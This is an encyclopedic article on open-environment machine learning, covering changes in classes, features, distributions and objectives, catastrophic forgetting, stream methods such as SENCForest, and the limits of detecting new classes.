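# Open-environment machine learning: learning when classes, features, data distributions and objectives change

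## What standard machine learning holds fixed, and how it can change

Open-environment machine learning is the study of learning tasks whose basic terms can change after a model is in use. Standard methods assume that four things stay the same from training onwards: the set of classes the model chooses among, the features that describe each case, the probability distribution of the cases, and the measure used to judge the result. Zhi-Hua Zhou (2022), in *Open-environment machine learning*, named the field and organised it around the failure of these assumptions. A task is a closed environment (Zhou writes "close environment") if all four assumptions hold, and an open environment if at least one of the four things can change in ways nobody knows in advance.

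Zhou's running example is a system that monitors a forest for disease. Sensors among the trees send signals, and a model trained on earlier signals uses them to identify the disease. All four assumptions can fail in this setting, and how each failure affects the model depends on how the model was trained.

### Learning in a closed environment

In supervised learning, a learner trains on examples that each pair an instance with a label. An instance is one case described by a list of feature values, and its label is the correct answer for that case. In the forest, an instance might be the readings of all the sensors around one stand of trees, and its label the name of a disease or "healthy". The feature space X comprises the features that describe the instances and the range of possible instances, and Y is the set of labels. The learner has to find a function f: X → Y that gives the right label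 for instances outside the training data.

A loss function ℓ puts a price on each error. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. What matters in the end is the average loss over all the cases the model may meet, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, define as the risk:

R(f) = E[ℓ(x, y, f(x))]

Here the pair (x, y) comes from a probability distribution P. Nobody can compute the risk, because P is unknown. The average loss on the n training examples, called the empirical risk, is easy to compute:

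R_emp(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(x_i, y_i, f(x_i))

Training in its plainest form means picking, from some family of functions, the one with the smallest empirical risk.

The law of large numbers is what justifies putting the second average in place of the first. For a function chosen before anyone looks at the data, and for losses between 0 and 1,

Pr(|R_emp(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The chance that the two averages differ by 0.05 or more is at most about 1.3 percent with 1,000 examples and below 0.01 percent with 2,000.

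Training, however, chooses f by looking at the data, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example of how this can fail badly. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. A classifier that stores the training labels and answers +1 to everything else has zero training error, but its risk is one half, no better than guessing. Limiting the family of functions prevents this. If the family has only m members, the probability that any of them has a gap of ε or more between its training error on n examples and its risk is at most 2m·exp(−2nε²). So with 3,000 examples, the training errors of a thousand candidate functions all fall within 0.05 of their true risks, except with a probability of at most about 0.0006.

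This theory allows P to be any distribution, but the same P must produce both the training examples and the later cases, and each example must be drawn independently. Independence fails in drug discovery, for example, because chemists select by hand the compounds they test. When the distribution in use differs from the one in training, the bound still holds for risk under the training distribution, but that risk no longer measures how well the function performs in use. Suppose, in the earlier example of the interval from 0 to 1, that the training distribution covers only the lower half. The function that always answers −1 then has zero training loss and zero risk. It is wrong on every input from the upper half, but more examples from the lower half would not reveal this. Thomas Dietterich makes the general point in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that learning theory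 offers guarantees only when the training and test distributions are equal.

### The four changes

The risk depends on the labels y, the instances x, the distribution P and the loss ℓ. Zhou's four changes correspond to these roughly one-to-one.

| What stays fixed | Closed environment | Open environment |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | every label in use satisfies y ∈ Y | some labels in use satisfy y ∉ Y |
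| Features | every instance in use satisfies x ∈ X | instances satisfy x ∈ X′, with X′ ≠ X |
| Data distribution | P_use(x, y) = P_train(x, y) | P_use(x, y) ≠ P_train(x, y), and P_use may keep changing |
| Objective | one performance measure M, known before training | M gives way to a different measure M′ |

Nobody can list in advance every disease that might reach a forest. An insect pest may invade from another region and do damage that no training example shows, and a classifier that must choose a label from Y will then be wrong. Dietterich's group at Oregon State University had this problem with a vision system for freshwater insects. The system was trained on images of 54 taxonomic groups and did well on a separate test set. But real net samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and because training had divided the whole space of images into 54 regions, the system labelled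 every twig as an insect. The group tried withholding an answer whenever the model's confidence was low. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, this rule rejected more than 20 percent of the known insects as novel and accepted more than 20 percent of the novel objects as known. A class that disappears is less trouble. Zhou holds that a learner can simply ignore it, although its disappearance changes the proportions of the remaining classes and is to that extent a change of distribution.

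Features disappear when sensor batteries run out, and new ones appear when foresters install more sensors. Both kinds of feature shift need attention. A linear model, for instance, multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results. When a sensor dies, its reading is missing from the sum, which can lower accuracy at once. The model also can't use a new sensor's readings until it has learned a weight for them.

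The third change is in the data distribution. Suppose the team trains its model on summer signals but wants it to work all year. Winter readings follow a different distribution, and the difference may lie in the inputs, in the proportions of the classes, or in the relation between input and label. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, would not call this drift, because they reserve the word for changes that nobody can foresee and count the yearly return of hot summers and cool winters as part of the process being learned. The disagreement is mostly resolved by considering what the training data covered. Winter belongs to the distribution if the model was trained on several full years with the date among its features, but the first winter is a change for a model trained on a single summer, even if the foresters could predict it.

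The objective can change even if the forest stays the same. At first, the operators dispatch many sensors to make the monitoring as accurate as possible. Once accuracy is fairly high, they dispatch the rest to keep the system working on as little energy as possible. The earlier estimate of accuracy is still correct, but accuracy is no longer what they are trying to improve. The objective can also change from one measure of predictive quality to another, such as from accuracy to F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The model with the best accuracy may not have the best F1. According to Zhou, researchers have rarely studied this kind of change.

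### Why simulating the changes is not enough

Zhou argues that training a large neural network on many artificially generated examples of altered conditions can prepare it for these changes only when users know, or can at least estimate, what will change and how. In most practical tasks they do not. New classes are the clearest case, since it is hard to invent training examples of a disease nobody has imagined, and a model that covered every possible class would be impossible to train or would require far too many resources.

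Dietterich reaches a similar conclusion with a more general argument. A car starts only if it has fuel, a charged battery, working parts and no potato in the tail pipe, and the list of such conditions has no end. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. The ramification problem is that nobody can list all the consequences of an action either. Even a complete model would be undesirable, he argues, because the error rate of a learned model grows roughly in proportion to its complexity divided by the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous training set.

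Zhou's objection is strongest when the change is unforeseen, as his definition of an open environment requires. Engineers know that sensor batteries run out, and can imitate this by deleting readings at random from the training data. They can also anticipate seasonal changes using records from other years. But nobody can simulate the signature of an unknown pest, or the effect on the readings of an event that has never happened near the sensors.

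Zhou distinguishes open-environment learning from reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries out actions, receives rewards and gradually explores its problem instead of depending on a fixed set of labelled examples. He argues that this exploration helps only while the problem stays the same, because what the learner found out earlier may no longer be valid once the problem changes. He grants that researchers have adapted reinforcement learning to changed environments, but says that with these methods, changes should not be frequent or continuous. The two therefore differ more in the conditions they typically assume than in principle.

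### Data that arrive as a stream

Signals from a forest arrive one after another for as long as the system runs, and Zhou poses most of his problems in this setting. Read and Žliobaitė define a data stream as a way of accessing data in which instances reach the algorithm one at a time, in order, from a sequence that is in theory infinite. A supervised learner deals with at least two streams. One contains instances that need a prediction now, and the other contains labelled examples, which arrive at least one step later because there is no need to predict a label that is already available.

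Zhou describes how a model should handle a new class. It should keep predicting known classes correctly and flag any instance of an unknown class, for which the user then creates a label. After a few more instances, the model should learn the class and predict it like any other. The update has to work from little data, because the forest owner cannot wait for thousands of infested trees. Ideally, it should also not require storing all past data and retraining on them.

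"Ideally" is Zhou's own word, and researchers disagree about how binding the last requirement is. Read and Žliobaitė informally surveyed contacts in banking, finance, energy management and medicine who work with streaming data. They mainly argue that a stream does not by itself require a single pass over the data, or any particular limit on memory and time. In their view, researchers often treat storing instances as taboo without asking whether the application rules it out. By contrast, *Learnability with Time-Sharing Computational Resource Concerns* (2023) starts from the fact that a stream can be endless and too large to handle in time. What a learner achieves then depends on both how much data it has received and how much of that data the available computers can process. The paper measures this processing capacity by "data throughput", the percentage of the data that can be learned per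 unit of time.

Some devices have too little memory to store past examples. The small processors inside wearables and environmental sensors have from kilobytes to a few megabytes (an Arduino Uno or Mega has between 1 and 8 KB), so a learner must process each example once and discard it. *Towards Stream Learning on Embedded Systems* (Buschjäger, Gunasekara and Gomes, 2026) tested seven current stream learners on 13 streams, the longest with 11 million examples, under memory budgets from 128 KiB to about 8 MiB. Two common kinds of incremental decision tree grew by median factors of 7.37 and 5.87 over a stream. Two well-known adaptive ensembles, which combine many trees and replace outdated ones, could not meet the 128 KiB budget in any configuration, though they ranked best when the budget was large. Only two of the seven methods, both compact designs, stayed within the smallest budget on all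 13 streams. The measurements come from reference software on ordinary servers, so they apply to the algorithms rather than to any particular chip. Still, even a learner that updates one example at a time may well outgrow the available memory.

Whether a forest monitor can store its past readings depends on where the learning happens. If the sensors only transmit and a server does the learning, years of readings will probably fit on a disk, and the main burden is repeated retraining. If the learning happens in the sensors, they can't store that much data.

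### Catastrophic forgetting

A learner that keeps no old data has to update its model from new data alone. In neural networks, this leads to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. McCloskey and Cohen first recognised the effect in 1989, according to *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017). Forgetting happens because the network uses the same weights for all classes, and a training step that improves its answer for a new class changes those weights without accounting for the old classes.

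On this point Zhou cites Pfülb and Gepperth (2019). *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* used nine image datasets with ten classes each, training networks on some of the classes and then on the rest. Its rules imitated practical use: no old data could be stored, settings could not be chosen with hindsight, and the resources needed per update could not grow with the number of earlier tasks. No network avoided forgetting across all the datasets and tasks. The study also tested elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier task. This method helped when the second task added a single class to nine others, the case most like a forest monitor learning one new pest. But the benefit shrank when the experimenters could not use old data to decide when to stop training, and the method failed with five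 old classes and five new ones. No network, even the plainest, showed forgetting on a popular test in which the second task only rearranges the pixels of the images, so good results on that test are weak evidence that a method prevents forgetting.

Forgetting persists in larger models. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) studied language models with up to 12 billion parameters and traced much of the forgetting to the output weights of words that rarely appear in the new text. Their change to the training procedure needs no old data and removed between 39.4 and 67.9 percent of the forgetting in seven stable configurations.

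Some apparent forgetting is reversible. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a network on two sets of invented biographies and then on new ones that overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although those biographies never reappeared, and later declined slowly and permanently. In their explanation, the new training first pushes all the old internal representations in a common direction, which hides the old facts without erasing them. The network's normalisation step, which rescales its internal signals, undoes this shift once the network has learned the new facts. Smaller changes specific to each fact continue to accumulate and cause the lasting damage. The recovery only partly helps a model learning from a stream, because the model must also answer correctly during the collapse.

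The usual remedy for forgetting is to store old examples and retrain on everything, or at least to mix some old examples into the new ones. Zhou argues that frequent retraining on all received data may require unbearable amounts of computation and storage. Continual learning methods, which try to make networks resist forgetting, generally need many passes over large batches of data, and he thinks this raises the same difficulty on a large stream.

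### Where the term comes from

The idea of open-environment machine learning is older than the name. *Learnware* (Zhou, 2016), a two-page article, proposed a market for trained models, each with a specification of what it is good for, so that people could adapt a suitable model instead of building their own. These models would have to be reusable, comprehensible and "evolvable", meaning able to adapt by themselves when their environment changes. Under evolvability, the article lists changing distributions, new classes and changing features, which are three of the four changes that the field later covered. It doesn't list changing objectives, but as an early step towards reusable models it cites a paper on adapting a classifier to a new performance measure. Zhou cites that paper again in 2022 when he discusses varied objectives.

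The 2016 article also refers to the address on robust AI that Dietterich gave that year as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which he described the insect classifier. Dietterich distinguished "known unknowns", the uncertainties that a system represents explicitly, from "unknown unknowns", the parts of the world that its model leaves out, and argued that AI research had reached the point where it must deal with the latter. In a later talk, *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) placed his own address after Eric Horvitz's 2008 address, "Artificial Intelligence in the Open World".

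There has been some confusion between Zhou's term and "open-world machine learning", which was already in use when he chose his own. Zhou notes that others had applied the older term to learning with unseen classes or with out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs that do not come from the training distribution. He counts learning with unseen classes as a closed task if people know in advance which classes are missing from the training data, and as a case of new classes if they do not. Out-of-distribution data fall under his category of changing distributions, but a single different distribution is easier to handle than one that keeps changing.

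Open-world machine learning overlaps substantially with Zhou's open-environment machine learning. On the UIC page *Open-World Machine Learning and Classification*, Bing Liu says an open-world learner should reject instances of unseen classes, identify those classes, and then learn them without retraining from scratch or catastrophic forgetting. Zhou's procedure for a new class is almost the same. A more recent survey, *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025), also lists shifting distributions among the sources of uncertainty in an open world. Zhou's term is broader mainly because it also covers changes in features, as when sensors fail or are added, and changes in objectives, as when operators start to care about energy.

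## Detecting a new class in a stream and adding it to the model

Detecting a new class, classifying everything else and updating the model are separate tasks. *Classification under Streaming Emerging New Classes* (Mu, Ting and Zhou, 2016) combines them in a loop. A detector checks each instance as it arrives. A classifier labels the instances that resemble a known class, and the rest go into a buffer as candidates for a new class. When the buffer is full, the system uses its contents to update the detector and the classifier, empties it, and continues with one more known class.

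The training labels come from {1, …, K} and the true labels in the stream from {1, …, M}, where M is larger than K and the learner knows nothing about the extra classes. In the hardest version of the problem, the learner also receives no labels after deployment. Zhou's later description makes the problem easier, because a user names the new class. Without that user, a model can learn to recognise "class 3", but someone still has to find out that it is bark beetle damage.

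### How the task differs from its neighbours

Several other tasks involve classes missing from the training data. They differ mainly in what is assumed to be known about those classes.

| Task | Assumption about classes missing from training | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with a reject option | there are none | withholds answers that are likely to be wrong |
| Open-set recognition | they may occur, and nothing is known about them | rejects their instances as unknown |
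| Category discovery | unlabelled examples of them are already at hand | groups the examples into classes |
| Zero-shot learning | descriptions of them are available in advance | classifies their instances using the descriptions |
| Class-incremental learning | someone has already identified their examples | adds them to the model |
| Learning with emerging new classes | they may occur, and nothing is known about them | flags their instances, collects them and learns the class |

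Zhou draws most of these distinctions. A zero-shot learner might recognise a pest it has never seen because an entomologist has described the pattern of damage, so the pest is missing from the training data but not unknown. Open-set recognition needs no such description, but it only rejects instances of unknown classes. *Category Discovery* (2025) points out that it doesn't group the rejected instances, whereas category discovery sorts a whole unlabelled dataset into groups. A stream never provides the whole dataset. Class-incremental learning covers the last step of the loop, adding the new class to the model, but Mu and colleagues note that most work on it leaves identifying that class to some other mechanism.

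### Isolating unusual instances with random trees

SENCForest, Mu and colleagues' method, performs all three tasks with the same set of decision trees. It builds on the isolation forest, an anomaly detector that Liu, Ting and Zhou published in 2008. To grow one isolation tree, the algorithm draws a random subsample of the training data, picks a feature at random, and splits the subsample at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It keeps splitting each part in the same way until every instance is alone.

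Random cuts tend to isolate unusual instances quickly. If a sensor's readings are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 40, a first cut chosen at random between 10 and 40 has a 90% chance of falling above 13 and isolating the 40. Isolating the 12 takes at least two cuts, one on either side. An instance's path length is the number of branches between the root of the tree and the instance's final region, called a leaf. An isolation forest averages this number over many trees, and a short average path indicates an anomaly. The procedure doesn't use class labels.

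SENCForest used 100 trees in the experiments, each grown from 200 instances, and stopped cutting once a region held fewer than 10. In every tree, it then divides the leaves into normal regions with long paths and anomaly regions with short ones. It lists the path lengths of all the leaves in ascending order and tries each place where the list could be split into a left part L^l and a right part L^r. The chosen threshold is the one that makes the standard deviations σ of the two parts most nearly equal:

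τ̂ = arg min over τ of |σ(L^r) − σ(L^l)|

For the path lengths 2, 3, 3, 8, 9, 9, a split in the middle leaves two parts with a standard deviation of 0.47 each, so the difference is zero. Moving the split one place to the right gives standard deviations of 2.35 and 0. The rule finds the gap here without manual tuning. But it would also split the evenly spaced list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in the middle, which has no gap. Some regions therefore count as anomalous even if they contain nothing unusual.

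### Telling a new class from odd members of known classes

A short path alone can't identify a new class, because known classes have unusual members too. Mu and colleagues assume that these unusual members lie at the fringe of the known data and that a new class lies further out. Within each anomaly region, they compute the mean c of the training instances and draw a ball centered on c, with a radius equal to the distance from c to the farthest of those instances. They treat a later instance in the region as an unusual member of a known class if it falls inside the ball, and as a member of a new class if it falls outside.

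If a region contains three training instances at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 3), their mean is (1, 1). The farthest instance is 2 from the mean, so the ball has radius 2. A new instance at (2, 2) is 1.41 from the centre, so the tree treats it as known. One at (4, 1) is 3 away, so the tree votes for a new class. If a region contains only one training instance, the radius is zero and the tree labels almost any instance that falls there as new. This makes single trees unreliable, so the forest returns the most common answer among its trees.

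SENCForest also uses the trees as its classifier. During training, it counts how many instances of each class fall into each region, which is the only step that uses labels, and then discards the training set. If a tree does not flag an instance as new, it assigns the instance the most frequent class in its region.

The approach relies on the new class being more abnormal than the anomalies of known classes. Zhou considers this reasonable in many real tasks but not in all. If an instance of a new disease falls in a normal region, the model gives it a known label, however far it is from the training instances there.

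### Updating the trees without the old data

When the buffer is full, SENCForest treats everything in it as one new class. For each tree, it draws a sample from the buffer and sends the instances down the branches to the leaves. SENCForest must regrow any leaf that receives some of them, but the leaf's training data no longer exist, so it makes pseudo-instances to replace them. For example, if the leaf's record lists three healthy instances, it places three healthy copies at the leaf's centre, adds the new instances, and grows a small tree from the mixture. The other leaves stay the same.

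Because the copies are identical, no cut can separate them, and they end up together in one leaf of the new subtree. Mu and colleagues' conclusion that the update leaves predictions for the known classes unaltered seems too strong, because real healthy instances are scattered around the centre, and a new cut may separate some of them from the copies. Cutting also stops below 10 instances, so a leaf with three healthy copies and five new arrivals remains whole, with the new class in the majority. Still, the changes stay within the leaves that the new class reaches, whereas the shared weights of a neural network would spread them to other classes.

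To limit its size, each forest covers only a set number of classes, three in the experiments, and the system starts another forest for later ones. When there are several forests, the system predicts a new class only if all of them do. Otherwise it predicts the known class with the largest share of votes in its own forest. The system retires a forest that has not predicted a known class for a long time. If memory is full and no forest is idle, it retires the one that has made the fewest known-class predictions.

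Zhou's remark that a learner can ignore a class that has disappeared holds only if the class does not return. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) uses the term "recurring class" for one that returns after the model has forgotten it to save memory. If a pest comes back every ten years, SENCForest might well have discarded the forest that recognised it, and would then have to detect and learn it again.

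### Measuring detection and accuracy

Suppose that 200 instances arrive and 50 of them belong to a new class. The detector flags 60, of which 45 really are new. Its precision, the share of flagged instances that are new, is 45/60 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of new instances that it flags, is 45/50 = 0.90. The F-measure combines them:

F = 2 · 0.75 · 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

The other 15 flagged instances come from known classes, so 135 of the 150 instances from those classes reach the classifier. If it labels 126 of them correctly, the overall accuracy is (45 + 126)/200 = 0.855. Mu and colleagues call this measure EN_Accuracy.

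The SENCForest experiments used a synthetic dataset and four real ones, which covered network intrusions, forest cover types, physical activities recorded by smartphones, and handwritten digits. In each of ten trials per dataset, the initial model was trained on two randomly chosen classes. A third class appeared in the first part of the stream and a fourth in the second. On the real datasets, the initial training set had 500 instances per class, the buffer held 250 instances, and the two parts of the stream had 1,000 and 1,500. SENCForest received no labels after deployment. The competing methods received true labels at every model update, and one of them, LACU-SVM, also used a separate set of unlabelled data.

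SENCForest had the highest F-measure on all five datasets. Its lead was statistically significant in every comparison except those with LACU-SVM on the digits and with ECSMiner, a clustering method, on forest cover. A plain isolation forest paired with a separate classifier did worse on every dataset, significantly so on four, which suggests that the extra division of the anomaly regions helps. SENCForest also led in overall accuracy, together with a variant that passed known instances to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that needed all the old data. However, Mu and colleagues think that a wider search for settings might have helped two of the weaker detectors, though they consider such a search impractical for streams.

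In a longer test, twelve new classes of digits appeared one after another, with old digits reused after a period of absence. SENCForest kept its accuracy with no more than three forests in memory, while LACU-SVM and ECSMiner became less accurate. SENCForest also kept its accuracy when two new classes appeared at once, but it learned them as a single class, so users who want to tell them apart must first cluster the buffer.

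These streams made detection easier in one respect, since all the classes in a period were equally common, so a third of the first 1,000 instances belonged to the new class. Even a perfect detector would have needed to see about 750 instances to fill the buffer, and until then the model could only label instances of that class "new class". Zhou acknowledges this delay and mentions later work on updating from fewer examples.

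### When the new class is rare

A new pest would probably account for a smaller share of readings than the new class does in the worked example. If only 10 of 1,000 instances are new, the same detector, which catches 90 percent of new instances and wrongly flags 10 percent of known ones, will flag 9 new instances and 99 known ones. Its precision drops from 0.75 to 0.08. A buffer of 250 flagged instances would contain about 21 from the new class and 229 from known classes, and SENCForest would label them all as new. Overall accuracy would fall only from 0.855 to 0.84 if the classifier performs as before.

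Li, Malialis and Polycarpou (2026), in *Resilient Class-Incremental Learning*, designed SCIL, a method for streams with one large class and several rare ones. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an instance and then tries to reconstruct it. The network has learned to reconstruct known classes, so a large reconstruction error suggests a new class. SCIL predicts a known class for each instance, then compares the instance's error with the largest error among the stored instances of that class. If the new error is larger, the instance joins a separate queue, and 30 such instances are enough to create a new class.

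Before training on this queue, SCIL tries to remove instances of known classes from it. It finds a robust centre of the queue and keeps only the instances closest to it, in a proportion that depends on how dense the group is. It also generates artificial examples of rare classes by interpolating between stored ones, so that the large class does not dominate training. Li and colleagues report that SCIL outperformed the methods they compared it with on synthetic and real data. They judge it partly by the geometric mean of the recalls of all classes, which falls to zero if the model misses any class completely, a failure that overall accuracy would hide. SCIL can still reinforce its own mistakes because it trains on its own predictions as if they were labels. For example, if it classifies an instance of a new pest as healthy, it will later train on that instance as a healthy example.

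Known classes may also change, which raises the reconstruction error too. If the autoencoder retrains whenever errors rise, it may learn to reconstruct a new class before anyone has noticed it. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) therefore uses two copies of the autoencoder. One retrains after every detected change, while the other looks for new classes and stays unchanged until someone confirms that a class is new. For comparison with later data, the method stores up to 1,000 past errors instead of the instances themselves, so memory use does not grow with the number of features. Komorniczak found it competitive with current detectors on 1,950 synthetic streams. However, because the second copy stays unchanged, it will flag known instances as new if they have drifted far enough.

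### Adding a class to a neural network

A neural network can limit catastrophic forgetting by training on stored examples of the old classes along with examples of the new one. iCaRL, an early method of this kind, also uses knowledge distillation, which trains the updated network to reproduce the old network's outputs. If the memory for stored examples is fixed, the number kept per class falls as classes are added. A memory of 2,000 examples can hold 200 per class when there are 10 classes, but only 20 per class when there are 100.

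Penalty methods store no examples. Elastic weight consolidation, which Pfülb and Gepperth tested, adds a term to the loss on the new data:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i is a weight of the network, θ_i* is its value after the earlier training, and F_i estimates how much the network's answers on the old classes depend on that weight. The method has to store θ_i* and F_i for every weight, so a network with 100 million weights needs another 200 million numbers. The constant λ is also hard to choose, because the network cannot learn the new class if λ is too large and forgets the old ones if it is too small, and there is no old data to check for forgetting.

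Another approach is to freeze most of the network after the initial training. The frozen layers turn an image into a list of features, and the method represents each class by a prototype, typically the average of its examples' features. A few labelled examples are then enough to add a class. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) compared three prototype-based methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks first learned seven classes from full training data and then the other three, one at a time, from 1, 5 or 10 labelled images each.

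A model that learned only the seven original classes would misclassify every image of the other three. If all ten classes are equally common in the test set, its overall accuracy would be seven tenths of its accuracy on the original seven. The table compares this figure, calculated from the reported accuracies, with the methods' results, all in percentages.

| Method | Accuracy on the 7 original classes | Expected on all 10 without learning more | Achieved with 1 image per new class | Achieved with 10 images per new class |
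|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPR | 74.0 | 51.8 | 47.3 | 52.1 |
| OrCo | 95.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 78.7 |
| ConCM | 94.2 | 66.0 | 72.2 | 84.7 |

The new classes accounted for 30 points of overall accuracy, and with ten images per class, ConCM gained almost 19 of them. SPPR gained practically nothing overall, and with one image per class it lost more on the old classes than it gained on the new ones. The experiments were a university class project that used simplified versions of all three methods, so the ranking may not hold for the originals. They do show that reporting only the final accuracy, or comparing it with a weak baseline, can be misleading. The classes it wasn't trained on lowered the accuracy of Bhatti and colleagues' own baseline no more than they would lower any model's, but that baseline started with only 61.4 percent accuracy on the original seven classes.

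### What pretrained networks can detect

The same project also tested detection, with six of the ten classes known and four unknown. Bhatti and colleagues took three large image networks that others had already trained, kept them frozen, and fitted a simple classifier for the known classes on top. They compared four scores for deciding whether an image was unknown. The most consistent was the energy, which is computed from the classifier's raw class scores z_1, …, z_K:

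E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k)

A high energy suggests an unknown class. The energy depends on the level of the scores as well as the differences between them, while the usual probabilities depend only on the differences. Scores of 8, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 3, −4 and −5, with the first class almost certain in both cases. But the energies are about −8 and −3, and the higher energy in the second case reveals the weaker overall response.

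Bhatti and colleagues set each threshold so that the system rejected 95 percent of the unknown images, then measured what share of the known images it still accepted. With two convolutional networks, the older ResNet-50 and the more recent ConvNeXt-Tiny, it accepted no more than 16 percent. With CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, it accepted 62 percent when it used the energy. CLIP's features are clearly much better for this purpose, but the system still rejected more than a third of the images it should have classified. The unknown classes were also everyday ones, such as ships and trucks, that were very probably in CLIP's own training data, so they were new only to the small classifier on top.

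Results in text classification are similar. *BOLT* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods for rejecting texts from unknown classes and 7 for sorting texts into known and new categories, using 12 datasets. Most methods fitted the training distribution too closely and handled unseen classes poorly. The paper's own lightweight variants, based on large language models, looked promising by comparison. *Beyond the Known* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model adapted to recognise unknown classes consistently beat earlier methods on six benchmarks. These results cover the first step of the loop, or at most the grouping of new texts, but not repeated updating.

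Costache, Dragomir and colleagues (2026) test repeated updating in *MOSLD-Bench*, a benchmark of about 960,000 texts, mostly news, in 12 languages. A classifier starts with four topics, and new ones appear in three stages until there are between 10 and 14. At each stage, their procedure treats the 15 percent of texts with the highest energy as outliers and clusters them. It then extracts ten keywords per cluster and retrains the classifier on the 40 percent of each cluster that best match the keywords. The procedure receives no labels for the new topics but may keep all the original training data, which makes forgetting much easier to avoid than in a stream.

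In French, the simpler version of the procedure classified 85.9 percent of texts on new topics correctly at the first stage, 47.6 percent at the second and 29.3 percent at the third. In English, accuracy on new topics fell from 45.5 to 23.9 percent over the three stages, and in Romanian it never exceeded 4 percent. Accuracy on the original topics declined less, and at the last English stage it was 90.9 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for a classifier that was never updated.

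The fixed share of outliers probably explains part of the weakness. The first English stage has 21,000 texts, about 9,000 of them on new topics, but the procedure flags only 3,150. Even if every flag were correct, almost two thirds of the new texts would initially receive known labels. If no new topic had appeared, the procedure would still have flagged 3,150 texts and tried to make classes out of them. SENCForest avoids this problem because it flags each instance based on where it falls, so the number flagged can vary.

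### What a model with an open vocabulary still lacks

A large language model can avoid many of these steps because it takes the list of classes as part of its input. Adding a class only requires adding its name to the list. This changes no weights, so the model forgets nothing. If the user gives no list, the model can answer with any class it has a name for.

Detecting a new class is still a problem for a model given a fixed list of labels, because it has to recognise that none of them fits. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) showed that language models that matched humans when the right label was on the list had trouble when it was missing. Newer models may do better, but the finding explains why accuracy on ordinary classification tests is a poor guide to performance in an open environment.

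Costache and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the more open task of reading the texts, proposing names for any new topics, and then classifying the texts using the longer list. At the first stage, it reached 71.3 percent overall in French and 45.4 percent in Turkish, while their own procedure, which uses much smaller models, reached 88.9 and 50.7 percent. In Turkish, GPT-4o immediately proposed nearly all of the benchmark's original topics, and they suspect that it drew on its earlier training instead of discovering the topics in the texts. A high score on such a test could therefore come from familiarity with common newspaper sections, which doesn't help with a topic that nobody has written about yet.

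Without a list, answers also vary in how precise they are. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, on naming car models and aircraft types. Only 8.1 percent of its answers were wrong, but 74.5 percent were much too general, comparable to "dog" for a Samoyed. An instruction to be specific reduced the general answers to 45.6 percent but raised the wrong ones to 11.0 percent. The model was often capable of more precise answers, since only 24.6 percent were that general when the best of 64 attempts per image was counted. It was then trained further on 3,000 pictures of birds, with a reward for the most precise correct answer it could give. After this training, 5.1 percent of its answers on cars and aircraft were too general and 14.5 percent were wrong.

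The disease monitor may correctly answer "insect damage" for both a familiar beetle and an invader from another region, so the owner has no reason to suspect that anything has changed. The model can also describe the same new damage in five different ways, so that no one notices the cases belong together. And if nobody had described a disease when the model was trained, there is no established name for the model to produce. The system around the model still has to compare answers over time, gather the unexplained cases, and have someone judge whether they are a new disease before it can add a name to the list.

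## When a new class can be recognised at all

A detector can only use differences that exist in the data. Suppose a sensor's readings for healthy trees spread evenly from 0 to 10, and its readings for trees with a new disease spread evenly from 8 to 12. A reading of 9 could come from either group, so no rule can classify it with certainty. If diseased trees produce a tenth of all readings, the best rule flags only readings above 10. It misses half of the diseased readings, which is 5 percent of the total. If diseased trees produce half of all readings, the best rule flags everything above 8, even though this causes false alarms on a fifth of the healthy readings, or 10 percent of the total. The best rule depends on how common the disease is, which cannot be learned from training data on healthy trees.

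### What training on known classes can guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether an algorithm trained only on known classes can approach the lowest achievable error as its training set grows. It has to do so for every new class that might occur and for every share α of new instances. The risk of a rule h is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_known(h) + α · R_new(h)

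where R_known is the average loss on known instances and R_new the average loss on new ones. They proved that an algorithm can succeed only if the lowest achievable R_α equals the same weighted average of the lowest achievable R_known and the lowest achievable R_new. In the sensor example, a rule that never flags anything makes no errors on healthy trees, and a rule that flags everything makes none on diseased trees. Both minima are zero, so the condition demands a rule that makes no errors at all. The overlap between 8 and 10 rules that out.

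Detection can be impossible even when the new class does not overlap with the known ones. Suppose the healthy readings in training were 10, 11, 12 and 13. A reading of 11.5 might come from a healthy tree in one forest, but only from a tree with a new disease in another. The same training data could come from either forest, so the learner has no basis for classifying 11.5. More readings narrow the gaps without closing them, and a new class may lie arbitrarily close to the known ones. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable across all non-overlapping cases exactly when the number of possible instances is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels can take more than 10^1888 forms, and in the worst case a learner would need to see a large part of them.

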